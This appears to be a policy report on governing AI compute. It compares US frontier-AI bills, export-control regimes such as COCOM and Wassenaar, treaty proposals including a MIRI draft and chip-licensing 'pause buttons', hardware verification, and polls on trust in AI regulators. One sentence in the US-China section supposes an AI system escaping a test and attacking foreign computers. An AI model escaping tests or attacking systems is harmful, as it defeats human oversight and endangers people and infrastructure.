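The chip bills do not cover domestic training or the release of models. Three other proposals from members of Congress do, and the newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

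| Proposal | Backers | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

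The MONITOR Act is the closest to a reactor licence, because a developer would need permission before offering its product. The SAFE AI Act could give regulators more authority over compute, because a regulator that wanted to slow the growth of capabilities would probably have to limit the size of training runs or clusters. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which is almost a full generation of chips. None of the proposals is law, and any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to start again.

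In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing advanced AI through an independent oversight body. None of the three proposals takes this approach, probably in part because *Slaughter* removed a commission's main advantage and Congress would still have to wait for commissioners to be nominated and confirmed.

Commerce already has some of the necessary staff, in BIS and in CAISI, its model-testing office. Republican votes may matter too. The White House opposes new federal bodies for AI, so a Republican can more easily support a new office in an existing department than a new agency.

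Commerce is still an awkward choice. Its duties to promote and restrict exports conflict, and in June it shut down Anthropic's models with a private letter. A statute that lets Commerce block dangerous models would give such orders a much stronger legal basis. Unless the statute also requires published reasons and a prompt appeal, companies could have less protection than they do now, when the government has to stretch export law to reach them.

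A commission could still offer public votes, written dissents and seats for both parties. A quorum rule would protect it under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, because a stalled commission would force American developers to hold back finished models while their Chinese competitors kept releasing theirs, and few members of Congress would want to explain that to voters. The rule would not protect a commission under the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers proceed until the government objects.

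## International control of compute: existing regimes and proposed treaties

An American regulator could make American developers hold back a model, but it couldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from training one on chips it already owns. Only an agreement that includes China could do that, and no treaty governs compute. The evidence on how one might work comes from intergovernmental export-control groups, US-Chinese talks since September 2026, and unimplemented proposals.

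### One club with vetoes and one without

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and later from China. It met in Paris, kept its discussions secret and had no founding treaty. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan and Australia. They agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed every other member to approve an exception.

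COCOM's members agreed on export rules together, but each country was responsible for enforcing them. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines after telling Japanese officials that they were a simpler model. With controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, the machines could make quieter submarine propellers. COCOM learned of the sale only when an employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it.

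COCOM closed in March 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet Union, its main adversary. Its members invited Russia and other former communist states into a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and has 42 members, not including China. Members still agree on the control lists by consensus, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. If Germany refuses to license the sale of a machine and Italy then approves an essentially identical sale, Italy has to tell the other members within 60 days but doesn't need their permission.

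Under COCOM's rule, the United States would have needed its allies' consent to sell H200s to China in January 2026, but Wassenaar requires no such consent. Its members can veto additions to its control lists, and Russia has held up many of them since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States and several allies worked around this by adding matching controls on advanced chipmaking and quantum computers to their national lists.

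### How three governments aligned their rules on chipmaking machines

The most important allied controls on compute came about in a similar way. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell much of what American companies no longer could. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China by not issuing an export licence, but ASML's older machines could still make fairly advanced chips.

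In January 2023 officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington on restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, but published no text. Japan then required export licences for 23 types of equipment from July 23, and the Netherlands added some of ASML's older machines to its controls from September 1. Ministers in both countries used powers they already had. The Dutch controls took effect 329 days after the American ones, which gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

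Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, attributes the allies' cooperation to shared concern about China and to their alliances with the United States. The small number of suppliers also helped. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, while each of the nuclear-related goods that a similar club controls has 6 to 59.

Alignment came partly from American pressure. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some older ASML machines that the Dutch rule didn't cover, because they contained American parts. The Netherlands began licensing those machines itself 11 months later. The MATCH Act would write this kind of pressure into law. The arrangement is quicker than a treaty and has survived changes of leader in all three countries. Its legitimacy is weak because the public can't read what the governments agreed.

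### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

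Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Such an agreement would extend the two governments' 2024 understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

None of these commitments limits chips or training runs. The incident channel may still be useful, because an AI system that escapes a test in one country could attack computers in the other, and officials would need to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither side has written the commitments down, so neither government can verify or enforce them.

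Negotiations among many countries have moved more slowly. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

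### Four institutions built on access to chips

Researchers have written more detailed plans than governments have. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The table compares later designs, starting with the four institutions Belfield describes.

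| Design | Who decides | How votes work | How compliance is checked | What happens on exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic licensing | Each national regulator | No votes between states | Risk assessments, usage reports, audits of data centres | A company that refuses can't amass advanced chips |
| International AI Agency | Member states, through the agency | Left open | Remote monitoring, and inspections later | No penalty unless the chips agreement also exists |
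| Secure Chips Agreement | States that export chips, using the agency's findings | Left open | Chip registry and random audits | The country gets no large shipments of advanced chips |
| Allied partnership | The US government, after consulting allies | Allies have no formal vote | Shared risk assessments and records of training runs | Allies can withdraw their money and supplies |
| Pause button | A national regulator, a treaty body or a group of states | Depends on the body | Audits, a chip registry and records kept by the chips | The body can refuse to renew a chip's licence |
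| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | The United States and China | Both must agree | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up or disables its chips |

Belfield proposes institutions that build on one another. National regulators would first require risk assessments and might later require approval for each frontier training run. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would harmonise their standards and check that governments applied them. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to send large shipments of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. An allied partnership would train frontier models jointly.

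The agency would get its power from the chips agreement, which could start small. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part, and a chip registry could begin with reports from six companies. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country that lost access would fall behind within a few years. Belfield admits that the agreement might increase smuggling and that countries could resent it, as many resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He expects the agency to start without China, in which case it could harmonise the rules of friendly countries but couldn't assure them about China, their main competitor.

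*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), compared nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international oversight of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits from internationalising chip distribution. This makes sense because a cloud company can build a data centre in almost any country with enough electricity, while few countries make advanced chips.

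The partnership is the least international of the four in practice. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by one vote per country and by votes weighted by funding, and concludes that the United States probably wouldn't accept any of them because it could lose a vote or face deadlock. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter, which allies helped to fund while the United States kept first access to its capabilities. Allies could threaten to leave and take their chipmaking machines with them, though the East Asian allies depend on American protection. Belfield ranks the partnership above private and national projects on legitimacy and last on feasibility. The legitimacy ranking seems too high, since members would help fund the project without getting a vote.

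### A pause button without an owner

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how to stop a large training run. One method is offline licensing, in which a regulator gives each chip a budget of FLOP. When a chip has used up its budget, it shuts down or slows severely until the owner obtains a new licence. The owner can deliver the licence on a physical device, so the method works in a data centre with no internet connection. The regulator would ordinarily renew licences automatically, and would stop renewing them to pause AI development.

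The researchers think manufacturers could add a basic licensing mechanism to existing chips through a software update within about a year. However, a skilled attacker might forge licences, and a developer could split a forbidden training run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit. Limiting how fast chips can exchange data is already becoming less effective, because newer techniques can train large models over much slower connections.

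The plan does not specify whether a national regulator, a treaty body or a group of trusted governments would issue the licences. That choice matters more than any technical one, because the issuer could switch off much of another country's computing. Few governments would buy chips on those terms if the United States were the only issuer.

### A treaty run by two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete draft treaty. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states'. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American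 and Chinese inspectors. Several models released in 2025 would have broken the 10^24 limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The draft treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At peak speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster would be of limited use to a cheater. But the same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the treaty would rely on owners' honesty for the smallest runs that need approval.

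An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical staff. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could also amend the treaty for all parties. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote.

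Consensus is a bad rule for approving inspections. Under the proposed treaty, any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve the visit by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite default: an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's council votes to stop it. A compute treaty should copy that rule.

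Under the draft, each government would also watch the other with satellites and spies, and neither could interfere with the other's monitoring. If one found good evidence of a secret superintelligence project, it could take "protective actions", from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The draft obliges the other parties not to retaliate. It is hard to imagine either country honouring that promise after an attack on its territory.

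The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers do more with less compute. Officials would interview AI researchers and could place auditors in some organisations. A US law implementing these measures would face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedent, a 1979 attempt to stop a magazine from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works, ended when the government dropped the case.

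Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign soon. They suggest starting with declarations and secure channels between officials, followed by advance notice of large training runs, then negotiated limits. The September 2026 incident channel fits the early steps.

### What inspectors could verify today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and by how well they suit a treaty. The two ratings are far apart for eight of them.

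| What a treaty body needs to know or do | Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Measuring electricity use | Available, but can't by itself tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Count chips | On-site inspection | Available, but needs a lot of staff |
| Know where a chip is | Timing its replies to trusted servers | Near term |
| Know who owns it | A chip registry | Near term |
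| Measure how much it has computed | A FLOP meter on the chip | Needs research |
| Prove what it trained | Records that an inspector can replay | Needs research |
| Stop a forbidden run | An off-switch in the hardware | Needs research |
| Require several governments' consent | Shared cryptographic keys | Speculative |

Methods for locating chips are nearly ready, but methods for showing what the chips have been used for are immature. Location checks work because a signal can't travel faster than light. If a chip that should be in Europe replies too slowly, someone has moved it. A network for these checks might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

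Checking the computation itself is much harder. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers haven't properly tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. The model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and its developer could in theory have presented the run as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Nvidia's H100 can cryptographically prove some facts about its work, but at the time of the study that feature didn't work across several chips, and frontier runs use thousands.

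On-chip meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A programme that started in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The study's pessimistic estimate is that by about 2032 chipmaking will have spread to too many countries for a few governments to insist on the meters. Its optimistic estimate is that this will happen by 2036.

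Perfect security may be unnecessary. A government could take apart and alter a few chips in a laboratory, but altering thousands would be impractical, so the study recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering. A more serious danger is a hidden flaw inserted at the factory, which could affect every chip. Off-switches also raise a political problem because they would give a regulator more power than the IAEA, which can inspect a reactor but can't shut it down remotely.

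Until better hardware exists, a treaty would need inspectors with continuous access to data centres, as Scher and colleagues propose. This is technically feasible, but American and Chinese companies would have to let officials from a rival power work inside their most valuable buildings.

### Are treaties too slow, and do they last?

Comparable agreements have taken anywhere from six months to about 12 years to negotiate.

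| Agreement | Time to negotiate | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | About six months | One year | Still in force |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | About nine months | One year | Still in force |
| INF Treaty on missiles, 1987 | Six years, with a break | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I on nuclear weapons, 1991 | Nine years, with breaks | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
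| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | About 12 years | 90 days | Still in force |

The three treaties that were slow to negotiate required agreement on inspectors inside factories or military bases, unlike the two quick ones. A limit on training runs would have the same difficulty. A compute treaty could still be negotiated quickly if it only required governments to report large data centres, or if a crisis frightened both sides.

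A hastily drafted treaty can leave loopholes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". According to LawAI, the Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so the ban didn't cover it. The Soviet Union agreed to a better definition only in 1979. Developers would look for similar gaps in the definition of a training run, and a 12-year delay in closing one would span about six generations of chips.

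A treaty can be updated quickly even if it took a long time to make. The Montreal Protocol's members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change binds every member after six months, without new ratifications. This would be a good model for updating a compute threshold, though the United States would still have to adopt each new threshold separately.

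Treaties last much longer than American chip rules, which presidents have often reversed within months. The INF Treaty lasted more than 30 years. But both treaties in the table that ended were between Washington and Moscow, and a bilateral treaty ends when one side leaves. The Chemical Weapons Convention could survive the loss of a member. A compute treaty run by the United States and China would be much more like the INF Treaty, however many other countries signed it.

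Withdrawal clauses also give less protection for compute than for weapons that take years to build. Six months' notice would give a country with a large cluster enough time to train many models before it left. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to surrender or disable its chips during its 12 months' notice. A government that was leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply. Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger versions, such as off-switches that each side could use on the other's clusters, but these depend on hardware that nobody has built.

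COCOM lasted about 44 years without a treaty because its members all feared the Soviet Union, and it closed soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. This suggests that an informal agreement on compute among the chipmaking countries could last as long as they remain worried about China. An agreement with China would need a different shared fear, probably of AI itself, and the public record of the Shenzhen talks doesn't show that the two governments are frightened enough to let each other's inspectors in.

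## What surveys show about whom people trust to decide

A compute treaty would need voters to tolerate foreign inspectors in their country's data centres, and an American regulator would need them to accept that officials can hold back a product. Opinion polls are evidence of whether voters would accept these powers, so they help in assessing legitimacy. They provide almost no evidence about speed or expertise, because few respondents know how long BIS takes to write a rule or how skilled its engineers are.

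### Trusting an institution and giving it power

Surveys measure how much people support or trust a decision-maker. Its right to decide depends on the tests of democratic legitimacy described earlier, which an institution can pass or fail whether or not people trust it.

In 2018 the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how confident they were that various organisations would develop AI in the public's interest. University researchers scored highest, at 50%, followed by the US military at 49%. This doesn't imply that the military should license training runs. Respondents had less confidence in the federal government, state governments or the UN to manage AI, but those are the bodies with legal authority or a claim to it.

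Polls on Congress and the presidency show a similar mismatch. In the 2025 round of Gallup's survey of confidence in institutions (Gallup 2026), 30% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the presidency, against 10% for Congress. But when Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 24% chose Congress and 11% the president. The polls covered different groups of people on different dates, so the exact numbers aren't comparable, but the reversed order suggests that many people want Congress to have a power they don't expect it to use well.

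Public support still matters because politicians find it easier to repeal a rule that voters dislike, and a regulator that loses support whenever the other party wins an election will struggle to make its decisions last.

### Democrats and Republicans changed places

Most Americans are worried about AI and have little confidence in the people in charge of it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults conducted in late September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling institute. In the poll, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

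AP-NORC also asked which party people trusted more to handle AI. The Democrats got 23% and the Republicans 21%, a gap within the poll's 2.9-point margin of error, while 39% said they trusted neither. On Donald Trump's own handling of AI, 31% approved and 67% disapproved, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Although many respondents doubted the politicians who would have to act, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

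*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That small rise is the net result of two large shifts in opposite directions.

| Share with little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the US government to regulate AI: Republicans | 70% | 61% |
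| In the US government to regulate AI: Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| In US companies to develop AI responsibly: Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| In US companies to develop AI responsibly: Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The obvious explanation is that Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026. The same thing happens abroad. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most of the 25 countries studied, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI.

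Half the electorate's trust in the executive seems to depend on who won the last election, which is a problem for anyone who wants the executive to hold most of the authority over compute. Since *Slaughter*, a commission under the president's control might be no better trusted. But party loyalty explains only part of the distrust. Even with their own party in the White House, 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government on AI.

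Trust in federal agencies is low on other subjects too. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half of adults trust information from government agencies, and that trust in federal information has fallen on several major issues since 2024. An agency that stops a training run based on a secret test and unpublished rules would need a kind of trust that most Americans don't have.

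People don't trust companies much either, but on some questions they trust them more than the government. In the Pew survey, 59% lacked confidence in companies, eight points fewer than lacked confidence in the government. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust in organisations to use AI responsibly, which is the share of people who trust an organisation minus the share who distrust it. The federal government scored −28, one point below Hollywood, while AI companies scored −14. But that question is about using AI, and someone who fears government surveillance might still want the government to regulate companies. Net trust in AI companies also varied by income, from +11 among people earning at least $100,000 to −22 among those earning under $50,000.

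### Picking a regulator from a list

Most pollsters ask about one institution at a time, so a respondent can approve of all of them or none. In the Fox News question, voters had to choose one answer, and none came close to a majority.

| Who should oversee AI | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| The technology industry | 28% |
| State governments | 26% |
| Congress | 24% |
| The president | 11% |

In total, 61% of voters named the states, Congress or the president, so most wanted elected officials in charge, though they disagreed about which ones. The remaining 11% covers every other answer, so few voters could have named an expert agency or an international body. That is weak evidence against either, because people rarely name an institution unprompted if it doesn't exist yet.

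The president came last of the four, even though the executive branch makes most American decisions about compute. Voters may have been thinking of the president then in office. They may also have been thinking about AI in general, including chatbots for children and fake videos, issues where state laws are familiar and export licences are irrelevant.

Support for outside expertise looks stronger when people don't have to trade it off against anything. Gallup surveyed Americans in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Majorities favoured government regulation, shared rules among companies, testing by independent experts and developing AI with other countries. Only 19% of Republicans preferred that the United States develop AI alone.

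Those answers are compatible with the Fox results if people want experts to test models and politicians to decide how to act on the findings. Neither poll tested that directly. Gallup's question about allies is also a poor measure of support for the proposed allied partnerships, because a person can want to build AI with Britain or Japan without wanting either country to vote on American chip exports.

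### "The United States" and "the U.S. government"

Small changes in a question's wording can shift survey answers by more than most of the differences commentators write about. In March 2025, Pew asked Americans how much they trusted "the United States" to regulate AI effectively, and 47% expressed little or no trust. When it asked about "the U.S. government", 62% lacked confidence in 2024 and 67% in February 2026.

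The wording is a more likely cause of the gap than a real change in opinion. The two high readings of distrust came before and after the low one, so opinion would have had to improve sharply after Trump took office and then collapse. Different answer options can't explain the gap, because only 9% said they weren't sure in 2025, and even if all of them had chosen distrust, the total would have been 56%.

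People probably think of scientists, courts and companies when asked about the United States, and of politicians when asked about "the government." Republicans and Democrats both expressed less trust in the government than in the country. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States on AI. In 2026, at most 39% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats had confidence in the government, judging by how many said they didn't. An advocate of federal regulation could accurately quote one Pew poll and an opponent the other.

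When polls ask about the pace of AI, the totals are steadier, but the gap between the parties varies. A poll that YouGov (2026) ran for *The Economist* at the end of May found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, the gap in AP-NORC's poll was 22 points rather than five. Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown by then, which may have moved Republicans. But AP-NORC also asked specifically about AI in the United States, so some respondents may have had the race with China in mind. The data can't separate these explanations.

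### How other countries see Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The best evidence on international authority is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, the median share who expressed trust was 55% for people's own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

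An agreement on chips would depend most on the few places that make chips or chipmaking machines. Pew surveyed four of these places, but not Taiwan.

| Share with some or a lot of trust in | Own country | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 35% | 68% | 25% |
| Japan | 41% | 41% | 43% | 7% |
| South Korea | 55% | 58% | 53% | 21% |

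South Koreans trusted the United States on AI slightly more than they trusted South Korea. In the Netherlands, where ASML is based, 56% distrusted the United States. So a partnership in which the American government decides and its allies only advise might be acceptable to South Koreans but much harder to defend in the Netherlands. Support would also depend on who governed each ally. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that 53% of Australians on the political right trusted the United States, compared with 15% of those on the left.

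Americans trusted the EU about as much as they trusted their own country, and slightly fewer distrusted it than distrusted the US. That can't mean they would let the EU license training runs in Texas. Many were presumably expressing a vague good opinion of Europe, and 16% said they weren't sure about the EU, compared with 37% in Japan.

Trust in China to regulate AI was low in all four countries. But Pew asked about each power as a regulator, so none of these figures measures support for a treaty run jointly by the United States and China. A person who trusts neither might prefer a body in which each can block the other.

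China's position is better in poorer countries, and it may be improving. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 for *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). In the seven middle-income countries where it asked about regulators, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

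That 43% is more fairly compared with the nine middle-income countries in the 2025 survey than with the 27% from that year, because most of the countries surveyed in 2025 were rich. The medians for those nine were 50% for the United States, 42% for the EU and 39% for China. Against these, the American figure looks much lower in 2026 and the Chinese one a little higher. But the mix of countries also changed, and the 2026 group included Pakistan and Sri Lanka, which have close ties to Beijing.

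These answers may reflect people's general opinion of a country more than their views on AI policy. In 2025, 55% of Turks with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, against 21% of those with an unfavourable view. Miner (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, reports that general opinion of China has recently improved while opinion of the United States has worsened. A treaty body would start with the reputation of its leading members.

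In Pew's survey of 25 countries, people who are more excited than concerned about AI tend to trust regulators more. When asked about their own country, this was true in 19 of the 25, and the difference in Greece was 35 points. The people most worried about AI have the strongest reason to want controls, but they tend to be the least confident that their governments can apply them.

### Almost nobody asks about chips

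None of the questions above mentions export licences, training thresholds or clusters. In a June 2026 survey, Gallup found that 68% of American adults call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, but someone can use a chatbot every day without having heard of BIS. All of these polls came before the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the totals for chip licences in November, so even a well-informed respondent couldn't have known how many chips the government had approved for China.

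The closest topic to compute that pollsters usually ask about is data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. The 14-point drop for a $5 increase is larger than most of the party differences in the Pew surveys. Answers to polls on chip exports would probably depend just as much on whether the question mentions China's military, American jobs or Nvidia's revenue.

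In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 specialists from AI laboratories, universities and civil society. Of these, 98% agreed that the leading companies should test models for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit them, but the survey statements did not specify who should make the companies do so. Some respondents worked for those companies. Public opinion is no substitute for expert opinion, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that experts and the public differ widely on AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

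A better test would describe one decision, such as refusing to sell 20,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, and randomly tell respondents that Congress, the president, an independent commission or a treaty body had made it. Because the questions would otherwise be identical, any difference in support would come from the institution. Reliably detecting a five-point difference between two versions takes about 1,570 people for each, or roughly 6,300 for all four, which is more than Pew interviewed in February. The researchers could also ask whether respondents would obey the decision if they disagreed with it, which comes closer to measuring legitimacy than asking whether they like it.
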